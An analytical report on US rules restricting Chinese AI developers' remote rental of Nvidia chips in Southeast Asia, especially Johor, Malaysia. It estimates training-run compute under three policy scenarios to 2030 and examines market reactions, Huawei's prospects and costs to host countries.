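Johor has 8,542 megawatts of data center capacity in its pipeline, but buyers can't obtain it today, according to TechRepublic's *Malaysia Data Center Growth Surges as Johor Capacity Tightens*. Electricity and water constraints have limited approvals. A 100-megawatt facility with water-intensive cooling can use 4.2 million liters of water a day. In February 2026, Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim said that Malaysia had been restricting new data centers for one or two years, but that AI projects still had priority.

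Power therefore wouldn't have prevented a frontier-scale run in 2026, when 300 megawatts was enough with H100s, and considerably less with newer chips. But it is a serious obstacle to matching the American runs of 2030. One customer's training run on seven gigawatts of chips would need 8.4 to 10.5 gigawatts in total, roughly Johor's entire pipeline or more.

#### American bidders

Chinese developers have to compete with American companies for sites and chips. American cloud companies are investing more than $21 billion in AI infrastructure in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand, according to the Carnegie Endowment. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that the five best-equipped American developers probably accounted for less than half of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, which left plenty for others to rent. But OpenAI's and Anthropic's computing power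 is growing faster than the world total, so the leading developers' share could become much larger.

A Chinese developer renting chips abroad would have to compete with the prices in recent American contracts. Google agreed to pay SpaceX $920 million a month for about 110,000 chips from October 2026, or roughly $11.50 per chip-hour. Anthropic's contract for about 325,000 chips works out at around $5.30 per chip-hour. The chips in these deals differ, and the services included may differ too. But both prices are well above the $3.35 estimated for Alibaba in 2025, so a neocloud that can choose between an American and a Chinese tenant now has commercial as well as legal reasons to prefer the American one.

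#### The bill

Renting 50,000 GB300s for 90 days would cost about $360 million at Alibaba's estimated price and $1.2 billion at Google's. A developer can seldom rent a cluster that large for only 90 days. A three-year contract at Alibaba's price would cost about $4.4 billion, or $44 billion for a one-gigawatt cluster.

ByteDance and Alibaba could afford the smaller contract. Alibaba's subsidiary had already paid roughly $4.2 billion in advance to Megaspeed and other suppliers. ByteDance's loan, reportedly meant for Southeast Asian data centers, was about $29.5 billion, so the richest Chinese companies might be able to afford even the gigawatt contract. Moonshot, which gave up a $150 million deal in November, almost certainly could not. China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. ByteDance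 and Alibaba would therefore have to pay for the gigawatt contract mainly with borrowed money or income from their other businesses.

### Experiments and reinforcement learning

An AI lab needs much more computing power than its largest training run uses. OpenAI split its computing about evenly between research and serving users in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). In 2024, most of its research computing went to experiments rather than final training runs. If that was still true in 2025, final runs used less than a quarter of OpenAI's total.

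Chinese developers are further behind in total computing power than the size of one training run suggests. At the end of 2025, OpenAI was using about 1.7 million H100-equivalents and Anthropic about 1.2 million. Each had more than the roughly one million that all Chinese companies together were probably renting abroad in 2026. A Chinese developer that put its whole foreign cluster into one huge run would have little left for the experiments it uses to design the run.

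Experiments, however, are easy to spread across data centers. A developer can run one on 500 chips in Johor and another on 2,000 in Norway without connecting the two. It can also run many experiments in China on older chips.

Reinforcement learning is nearly as flexible, because a site that generates trial answers needs only a recent copy of the model, and the answers are small files. Sending each new copy of a large model may take an hour or more, but answers from a slightly outdated copy are still useful for training. A developer could therefore keep its best cluster for pretraining and spread the rest of its work over smaller data centers in several countries. As reinforcement learning takes a larger share of training, the size of the largest cluster will matter somewhat less.

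### Why a million rented chips do not add up to one large run

Chinese companies can't combine all the computing power they rent abroad into one training run, because the chips are rented by several rival companies and spread across many buildings on at least three continents, and much of the capacity is being used to serve users. If they could combine it for 90 days, they could complete a run of about 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP, more than twice Nesov's estimate for the largest American runs of 2026.

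If ten developers each had a tenth of the national compute total, used half of their share for inference, and put the rest into a single training run, each run would use about 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. That is a twentieth of the national total and less than a third of the compute used to train Grok 4.

The real distribution is more unequal, which helps the biggest tenants. ByteDance's planned cluster of 36,000 B200s in Malaysia could perform 2.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days if Aolani installed all of it in one place. Megaspeed imported more chips than that, but it had space at several sites in two countries. Whether a frontier-scale run is possible depends more on the size of the largest connected cluster with a single Chinese tenant than on the total.

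Blablová and Rahman make the same argument about chips inside China. They calculated in 2025 that Huawei's processors could in theory perform a combined 10²⁸ operations in a year. But dozens of developers shared the processors, many of the processors were running finished models, and large clusters of Huawei chips had a record of poor utilization. Blablová and Rahman concluded that the processors were probably not sufficient to create leading models.

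### Three scenarios to 2030

The table gives a rough upper limit for one 90-day training run abroad under three assumptions about US policy. Where it shows a range, the first figure assumes 16-bit arithmetic and the second assumes 8-bit. All the 2030 figures above the last two rows assume 8-bit.

| Scenario | Around 2027 | Around 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Access as it stood before November 2026 | 1.8 to 3.6 × 10²⁷ | 1.6 × 10²⁸ for each gigawatt |
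| Access under license | 2.7 to 5.4 × 10²⁶ | About 2 × 10²⁷ |
| Access closed | About 2 × 10²⁴ | About 2 × 10²⁴ or less |
| Largest American runs, in Nesov's forecast | 6 × 10²⁷ | 1 × 10²⁹ |

#### Access as it stood before November 2026

In this scenario, the government withdraws the November rule or approves nearly every application. The 2027 figure assumes that one developer rents all of Nusajaya, which would allow a training run about a third to three-fifths as large as the biggest American ones.

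The table's 2030 figures are based on a site filled with Rubin chips. One gigawatt of them could perform about 1.6 × 10²⁸ FLOP, more than ten times the largest run of 2026 but only a sixth of what Nesov expects by then. The Chinese developer would be roughly two years behind. With two gigawatts, its run could be about a third the size of the American one. If American runs instead kept growing fivefold a year, one gigawatt would provide a fiftieth of the compute they used.

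The developer would need a landlord to set aside a gigawatt for it by about 2028, and Nvidia to supply hundreds of thousands of its newest chips to a building with a Chinese tenant. The 51% quota for non-Chinese customers that Nvidia reportedly imposed in November would make this harder, though not impossible. If one cloud partner ran all of Nusajaya and rented 49% of it to ByteDance, that share could still perform almost 9 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days.

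The tenant would also have to trust the US government not to change its policy. After November 2026, few lenders would take that risk without charging heavily for it, so simply repealing the rule would probably not restore the market as it was.

#### Access under license

This is the legal position in December 2026, and its practical effect will depend on BIS's decisions. The table is based on the assumption that BIS lets a Chinese tenant use as many chips as it allowed G42 and Humain to buy in 2025, up to 35,000 GB300s each. A training run on that many chips could reach or slightly exceed half of Grok 4's training compute in 16-bit arithmetic. The 2030 figure is based on the same number of Rubin chips, which would allow a run about a fiftieth the size of the largest American one.

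BIS would probably approve even less than this for training, since it wrote the rule to prevent large Chinese training runs. It might more readily approve large clusters for inference, on condition that the operator monitors how the tenant uses them. The developer could then serve its foreign customers from the licensed chips and keep more of its own hardware for training.

Splitting a run among several providers would not reliably avoid the license requirement, because BIS counts linked data centers together. A developer that kept each site under the threshold of about 760 H100s would need more than 260 sites to match the 200,000 H100s in Nesov's estimate for 2026. The links between those sites would also be hard to overlook.

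The largest gap in the export rules is inside the United States, where a Chinese developer could in principle still train a frontier-scale model without a license. The five largest sites in Epoch AI's data are all American, and each has more computing power than Nusajaya. But the developer would have to outbid companies such as Google and Anthropic and find a landlord willing to face congressional scrutiny. A run of hundreds of megawatts seems very unlikely to go ahead this way, but a smaller one might.

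#### Access closed

In this scenario, BIS refuses nearly all licenses, and Congress passes the Remote Access Security Act or a similar law to cover data centers in the United States. Legal training runs abroad would be limited to about 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP in 90 days, the most that fits under the threshold.

Whether anyone exceeded the legal limit would depend on enforcement. A tenant using a 300-megawatt campus seems unlikely to stay secret for months, because satellites can show that the campus exists and many people would know about the tenant. A much smaller run is easier to hide. A neocloud that ignored the rule and rented out 5,000 B200s could host a run of about 3.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, fifteen times the legal limit but about a fortieth of the largest American runs of 2026.

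Developers would then have to train their biggest models in China. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) describes a Huawei data center in Inner Mongolia that has about 81,000 H100-equivalents and should reach 141,000 in early 2028. At 40% utilization, which would be good for Huawei chips, it could perform 2.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days now and 4.3 × 10²⁶ in early 2028. The expanded site, if used entirely for one run, could almost repeat Grok 4's training run nearly three years after that model's release. The site also needs about two and a half times as much electricity as Nusajaya for the same computing power.

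ByteDance has finished pretraining its Seed-OSS models on Chinese-made chips, according to Yicai Global's *ByteDance Trains AI Models on Chinese Chips* (2026). This is limited evidence that such chips could pretrain a model with 10 trillion parameters, because the Seed-OSS model that ByteDance published in 2025 had 36 billion.

Supply is the tighter limit. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps about 1% by 2028 if it can't get foreign memory. Epoch AI also calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times China's domestic supply of usable high-bandwidth memory in 2028, its output would be only about 11% of Nvidia's. Nvidia chips that Chinese companies have imported or smuggled would help for a few years, but a developer would have to gather enough of them in one place to replace a foreign cluster.

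## What does closing the route achieve, and what does it cost?

Closing the route would probably delay the growth of Chinese companies' total computing power by six to nine months, and it would hurt their largest training runs more. Landlords, neoclouds and lenders in Southeast Asia would bear most of the cost. Nvidia would lose little at first, because other customers are waiting for the same chips. By early December 2026 the November rule had been in force for just over two weeks, and no license decision under it seems to have become public. The evidence so far is mainly prices, forecasts and what people in the business have told reporters.

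### How the market has reacted

Some Chinese companies tried to secure chip capacity abroad ahead of the rule. On November 12, four days before BIS announced it, Reuters reported that a major Chinese cloud provider had discussed securing Nvidia capacity overseas, other companies had asked data center operators about reserving some, and smaller AI laboratories were considering it. The story, published in The Business Times as *China AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity amid spy scandal* (2026), relied on three unnamed people and did not mention a signed contract.

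The companies feared that a scandal at Nvidia would push Washington to act. Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive the same day, amid controversy over his relationship with Alice Huang, the former head of Megaspeed. According to 황 (2026), *美, 중국의 해외 AI 반도체 사용 막는다…동남아 AIDC '대출 리스크' 부상* ("US to block China's use of AI chips overseas; loan risk emerges for Southeast Asian data centers"), the suspicion that she spied for China is unproven, and Nvidia did not explain the resignation. Nvidia had opposed wider controls on foreign data centers, and The Information suggested that the coming rule was a sign that the company's influence in Washington was weakening.

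Chip sellers have since become stricter than the law. Nvidia earlier let cloud partners sell up to 49% of their services to Chinese customers, a quota it communicated verbally and applied only to new contracts (Stan (2026), in *Nvidia tells cloud partners to cap Chinese business at 49%, FT reports*). After the rule took effect, two people told CNBC that sellers were refusing to supply any neocloud that would rent any of the capacity to Chinese companies (Stan (2026), in *Nvidia sellers reportedly bar neoclouds from renting to Chinese firms*). The rule lets a data center rent these companies about 760 H100s without a license. Chinese startups with legal needs may still lose access, because such small rentals earn sellers too little to justify the risk of an export violation.

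Neoclouds in the Asia-Pacific region that had sold to Tencent and other Chinese companies now had excess capacity and were trying to sell it in the United States, Ronit Jain told Bloomberg. Jain runs Liquid Compute, a New York startup that is building an exchange for computing power. Its index of B300 rental prices fell from $7.72 an hour at the end of October to $7.19 on November 24, according to *B300 rental prices fall as Asia’s data centres look for US buyers* (Stan, 2026).

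The price fell only 7% and was still 58% higher than a year before. Some of the drop may have come before the rule, since the press reported Nvidia's quota on November 3. Thousands of B300s have been put up for resale, many originally meant for data centers with Chinese tenants. They should find buyers, because a new B300 order takes 26 to 40 weeks to arrive.

Inside China, by contrast, prices have risen. On November 9 Downing reported a black-market price of $2.8 million for a B300 machine, and by November 25 the price in Shenzhen was as high as $3.4 million. Downing called the machine a rack and the later report called it a server, but both probably referred to the usual eight-chip server, since a legal rack of 72 GB300s already costs more than $2.8 million. At $3.4 million, that is about $425,000 per chip.

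Falling prices abroad and rising prices in China are the best early evidence that the rule is working. They also indicate how much smugglers can earn. Nscale borrowed about $365,000 for every eight of its B200s, which are slightly older than the B300. Even if a B300 server costs twice that, a smuggler could make well over $2 million on one machine, before bribes and freight.

#### Beijing's reaction

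On November 17, China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures if the United States "insist[s] on going its own way" (Global Times, *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors*, 2026). The foreign ministry called the rule "economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction" the same day (Xinhua, *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"*, 2026). Neither ministry named a specific countermeasure. The statements came days before a summit between Xi Jinping and Donald Trump (Stanciuc, *China warns US of countermeasures over AI chip curbs*, 2026), so they were partly an opening negotiating position.

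China could do real damage because it dominates the supply of rare earths and other critical minerals. Garcia Herrero thinks the outcome depends on talks between the two governments before their trade truce ends on January 10, 2027. That is more than a month before existing data centers need their licenses, so Washington could drop the rule as part of a deal before it cuts off many tenants.

Beijing's complaint is somewhat at odds with its own policy. In 2025 it banned foreign AI chips from state-funded data centers to help Chinese suppliers. The government apparently wants Chinese companies to depend less on Nvidia, but at a pace it chooses.

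### The case for closing

BIS says it wrote the rule so that companies could not get around existing restrictions "through remote computing arrangements", according to CBS News' *After Nvidia scandal, Commerce Department moves to curb remote access* (2026). The argument is that a model trained on rented chips in Johor is the same as one trained in Hangzhou, so a control on shipments that ignores rentals mostly changes where Chinese companies train their models. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* describes cloud access as "a path of least resistance" around the chip controls.

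This view has unusually broad support in Washington. Republican John Moolenaar welcomed the rule, and Democrat Ron Wyden and Republican Dave McCormick sponsor the Senate bill that would go further. Trade Representative Jamieson Greer has defended the rule as a way to close off indirect access. Some researchers have also moved toward this view. In its comment on the 2023 chip rule, CSET advised against controls on American companies' cloud services to Chinese customers. Three researchers who have worked there now call the November rule "long-overdue" and expect it to help American laboratories widen their lead (Bresnick, Feldgoise and Dohmen, *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models*, 2026).

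Chinese developers have said that computing power holds them back. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, said in a 2024 interview that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, never money. In January 2026 Justin Lin, who then led Alibaba's Qwen models, said that serving customers used up most of his team's computing power, while OpenAI could devote huge amounts to research. These statements are consistent with the high price of servers in Shenzhen, though a developer that is behind has a reason to blame its chips.

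#### How much would Chinese companies lose?

IFP's October forecast allows a rough estimate of the delay from losing rentals. Without them, its total for China falls from 4.6 million to 3.6 million H100-equivalents in 2026, and from 8.8 million to 6 million at the end of 2027. If the two dates are about a year apart, the part that China owns grows by two-thirds a year. At that rate, it would reach 4.6 million about six months later than the total with rentals, and 8.8 million about nine months later.

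This overstates the loss if companies replace rented chips with bought or smuggled ones. It probably understates the loss for training, because so much of the rented capacity is Blackwell chips in large clusters.

The best argument against closing the route is that the US government is already undermining the policy by approving sales of H200s to China. Chinese companies lose access to rented chips when the contract ends, but they can keep the chips they buy. If they import the 480,000 H200s that The Substrate forecast for 2026, they will have replaced nearly half of the million H100-equivalents they were probably renting. It is hard to justify allowing the sale of one chip while forbidding the rental of a similar one. The rule's threshold covers rentals of H200s and even A100s, so the usual defense of the sales, that the H200 is a generation old, doesn't explain the different treatment.

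This is a good argument against the combination of policies. It could justify either looser rules on rentals or tighter rules on sales, and most members of Congress who have spoken about it want tighter rules on sales.

#### Chinese models on other companies' chips

The rule also leaves Chinese models running on American chips all over the world. DeepSeek publishes its weights, so anyone can sell access to its models, and Bresnick and his co-authors counted at least 16 providers based outside China, including Amazon, that offer its latest model. Moonshot also earns money this way, because a company that serves Kimi K3 and has more than $20 million in annual sales must negotiate terms with it.

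Closing the route hinders work on a Chinese developer's next model more than it limits the spread of its existing ones. A developer that loses its foreign cluster can still reach foreign users if it has a good model to publish.

### Could Washington keep access on terms?

BIS could license Chinese tenants on conditions instead of refusing them. It could limit the size of each cluster, allow only inference, require the operator to monitor usage, or keep leases short. The 2023 proposal for a know-your-customer scheme argued similarly that better information about cloud customers would let governments write more precise export controls.

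Supporters of this approach point out that the data center operator keeps possession of the chips it rents out. The operator can watch how a tenant uses them and can cut the tenant off, which nobody can do with a server in China. Nvidia is starting to collect the information such a system would need. Before it allocates chips, it now asks neoclouds for lists of their customers and each one's capacity needs (Faisal, *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs*, 2026). Malaysia is considering a law that would let its government monitor data centers and their use of advanced chips (AsiaOne, *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use*, 2026).

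Cutting off a tenant's access to rented chips is of limited use against training because it works only until the run is finished. After that, the tenant can download the model overnight, and no one can take it back. BIS would have about three months to detect a forbidden run and get the operator to stop it, even though the operator's whole business may depend on that tenant. The Megaspeed case gives little reason to expect this to work.

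The argument is much better for inference. A company that serves foreign users from rented chips needs those chips every day, so the threat to switch them off would remain effective for as long as the business lasted. BIS would also give Chinese companies a reason to behave well, which it can't do if it refuses everyone. The main objection is that foreign sales help pay for the next model, but that is true of almost anything a Chinese AI company sells, and the rule already makes an exception for recommender systems.

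BIS could test whether licensing can work by licensing a few inference clusters, having auditors compare usage records with the licenses, and publishing how often the two disagreed. If operators reported honestly, BIS could license more. Nobody has run this experiment, but the case-by-case review in the November rule legally allows BIS to try it.

### Nvidia, Huawei and the American stack

Nvidia makes the commercial case against restrictions as a strategic one. When reporters asked about its quota on Chinese customers on November 3, before the rule, the company replied:

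> "America cannot win the AI race unless America's AI infrastructure wins worldwide."

It added that US policy encourages cloud providers to build on American technology. The broader argument is that programmers who learn Nvidia's software keep buying its chips. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick made a similar argument in July 2025, when he defended selling weaker chips to China as a way to keep its developers hooked on American technology.

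The rule would cost Nvidia little while buyers are waiting six months or more for chips, because it can sell nearly everything it makes. It would start to cost Nvidia serious money when supply catches up with demand. IFP had expected Chinese companies to rent an extra 1.8 million H100-equivalents, or about 720,000 GB300s, by the end of 2027. At the roughly $45,000 a chip that Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary agreed to pay, those chips would cost about $32 billion, equal to 15% of Nvidia's revenue in its last financial year.

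#### Does a ban help Huawei?

If Chinese developers can't rent Nvidia chips, they will want more Huawei chips, but it is unclear whether Huawei can make enough. Garcia Herrero reports that Huawei's Ascend 950DT and a rival chip from Cambricon, another Chinese designer, perform 55% to 75% below an Nvidia H100, so it takes two to four of them to match one. Both companies depend on the Chinese manufacturer SMIC, whose limited capacity they share with makers of phone and car chips.

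Huawei could not quickly replace the foreign chips that Chinese developers rent. IFP estimated that Huawei would make between 155,000 and 400,000 H100-equivalents in 2026. At that rate, replacing a million rented H100-equivalents would take all of Huawei's production for about 2.5 to 6.5 years. Huawei was already selling all it could make, so extra customers in 2027 would lead to longer queues and higher prices first, and to more chips only later. Bresnick and his co-authors likewise argue that China can't produce enough advanced chips for its own companies, let alone for customers abroad.

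The stronger version of the argument that closing the route would help Huawei is about the 2030s. Higher prices would give Huawei more money for factories and memory. More importantly, developers who had to train on its chips would fix the software that makes them hard to use, and might then not return to foreign chips. This is plausible, and most technologies catch up this way.

Rentals were probably not preventing Chinese companies from adopting domestic chips. Companies were already adopting them while renting was legal, and Beijing was pushing them to do so. The November rule probably speeds up this shift somewhat, but China had already chosen it as policy.

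Much of this can be measured. If Huawei's output in 2028 is far above what analysts forecast before the rule, and Chinese companies are pretraining their biggest models on its chips, Nvidia will have been at least partly right. If Huawei's output is still a few percent of Nvidia's, the rule will have gained the United States several years.

### What it costs the host countries

Malaysia approved 385.7 billion ringgit ($92.1 billion) of data center investment between 2021 and mid-2026, according to Xinhua's *Data center projects in Malaysia likely affected by U.S. reshoring* (2026). In the first half of 2026, data centers and cloud services made up nearly 44% of all approved investment. The investors behind a good part of this money expected Chinese tenants.

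Some data center landlords can't easily replace their Chinese tenants. In the first half of 2026, DayOne earned 69% of its revenue from a single customer, which Reuters presumed was ByteDance, and 84.3% from its top two, according to 황. In October, a month before the rule, DayOne secured about $3.67 billion in additional financing for its Johor sites, and it will owe interest on that money even if ByteDance has to leave.

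Lenders are already more careful. In *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* (Mustaffa, 2026), Samuel Tan, a property consultant in Johor, said that money had not left the market, but that projects with mainly Chinese customers and no clear way to comply could have trouble finding funds. Garcia Herrero could identify only $3.6 billion of loans from Chinese and Southeast Asian banks to projects that get more than 80% of their revenue from Chinese sources, less than a tenth of the region's data center lending since 2023. She warns that the figure is low because the data are scarce.

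The most pessimistic forecast comes from an unnamed person in Shanghai who used to manage a Malaysian project. He told Mustaffa that up to half of the capacity customers had signed for in Southeast Asia "may not happen". He said some of it might never have happened anyway, because operators had reserved large amounts of electricity early to fix the price, half of it for Chinese clients. They did this because the possible profit was larger than the penalty for not using the electricity. His account is believable because Malaysia's 117 data centers have a combined maximum demand of about 23,500 megawatts, ten times the contracted capacity in Johor.

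People will also blame the rule for some problems it didn't cause. Malaysia approved 95.8 billion ringgit of data center and cloud investment in the first half of 2026 and 123.5 billion in the first nine months, so approvals fell from an average of 47.9 billion in the first two quarters to 27.7 billion in the third quarter. The slowdown began before the rule, and The Star's *Potential US curb damper on DC boom* (2026) notes that the industry already faced questions about its financing and returns.

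#### Will Americans take the space?

The usual reply to the host countries is that American companies will rent the capacity that Chinese developers give up. High rental prices and long waits for chips support this. Data centers near Singapore are useful to any company with customers in Asia, and the rule exempts American-owned buyers from the new country licenses.

But in November Trump also announced a plan to restrict American companies from building data centers overseas. Kenanga Research, a Malaysian firm, estimates that about 36% of the big American cloud companies' overseas capacity could move back to the United States, which would affect about 10% of Malaysia's data center pipeline. It thinks a complete withdrawal is unlikely, and the US government hasn't settled the details. Still, Malaysia has a fair complaint if Washington tells it to give up its Chinese tenants and then restricts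 American companies from building there.

#### Whose territory?

Malaysia's government has complained little in public. Trade Minister Johari Abdul Ghani said on November 18 that operators should comply with the American rule, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). His ministry later had operators told not to host or serve Megaspeed and the six related companies on the US blacklist. The loudest objections to American jurisdiction in Southeast Asia have come from China's government.

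Malaysia has grounds to object, though it has stayed silent. A Malaysian company that bought its chips legally, with no condition on who could rent them, now needs Washington's permission to sign a large Chinese customer under a contract that Malaysian law allows. The United States answers that countries have long attached conditions to the resale and use of sensitive technology, and that nobody has to buy Nvidia's chips. This argument is convincing for new sales, but less so for chips already installed.

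Investors deserve less sympathy than governments. BIS had publicly raised concerns about cloud access since 2023, and the House passed a bill on it in January 2026. Anyone who built a data hall for a single Chinese tenant after that was taking a known risk. But Washington had backed away from earlier restrictions, so a reasonable investor could have wrongly expected the route to stay open.

### Which disagreements could evidence settle?

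Garcia Herrero suggests watching rental prices, Malaysia's server imports, license approvals, canceled leases, and whether American cloud companies move into the vacated space. Some of these indicators, and a few others, would help show which side is right.

| What to measure | Would support closing the route | Would support its critics |
|---|---|---|
| Price of Nvidia servers in China compared with prices abroad | The gap stays wide because few chips get through | The gap narrows because smugglers meet the demand |
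| Huawei's output by 2028 | Close to forecasts made before the rule | Far above them |
| Space that Chinese tenants leave | Other tenants fill it within months | Halls stay empty and borrowers default |
| Usage records from any licensed clusters | Tenants break their conditions | Tenants keep to them |
| Gap between the best American and Chinese models | Grows by half a year or more | Stays about the same |

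The last row matters most and will be the hardest to interpret. American developers are trying to stop Chinese companies from training on American models' output while the US government restricts chips, as The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future* describes. If Chinese models fall further behind in 2027, either measure, or both, could be the reason. Job postings, research papers and the size of new models might help separate the two effects. A company short of chips would train smaller models, while one that had lost American output would have to spend more on making its own training data.
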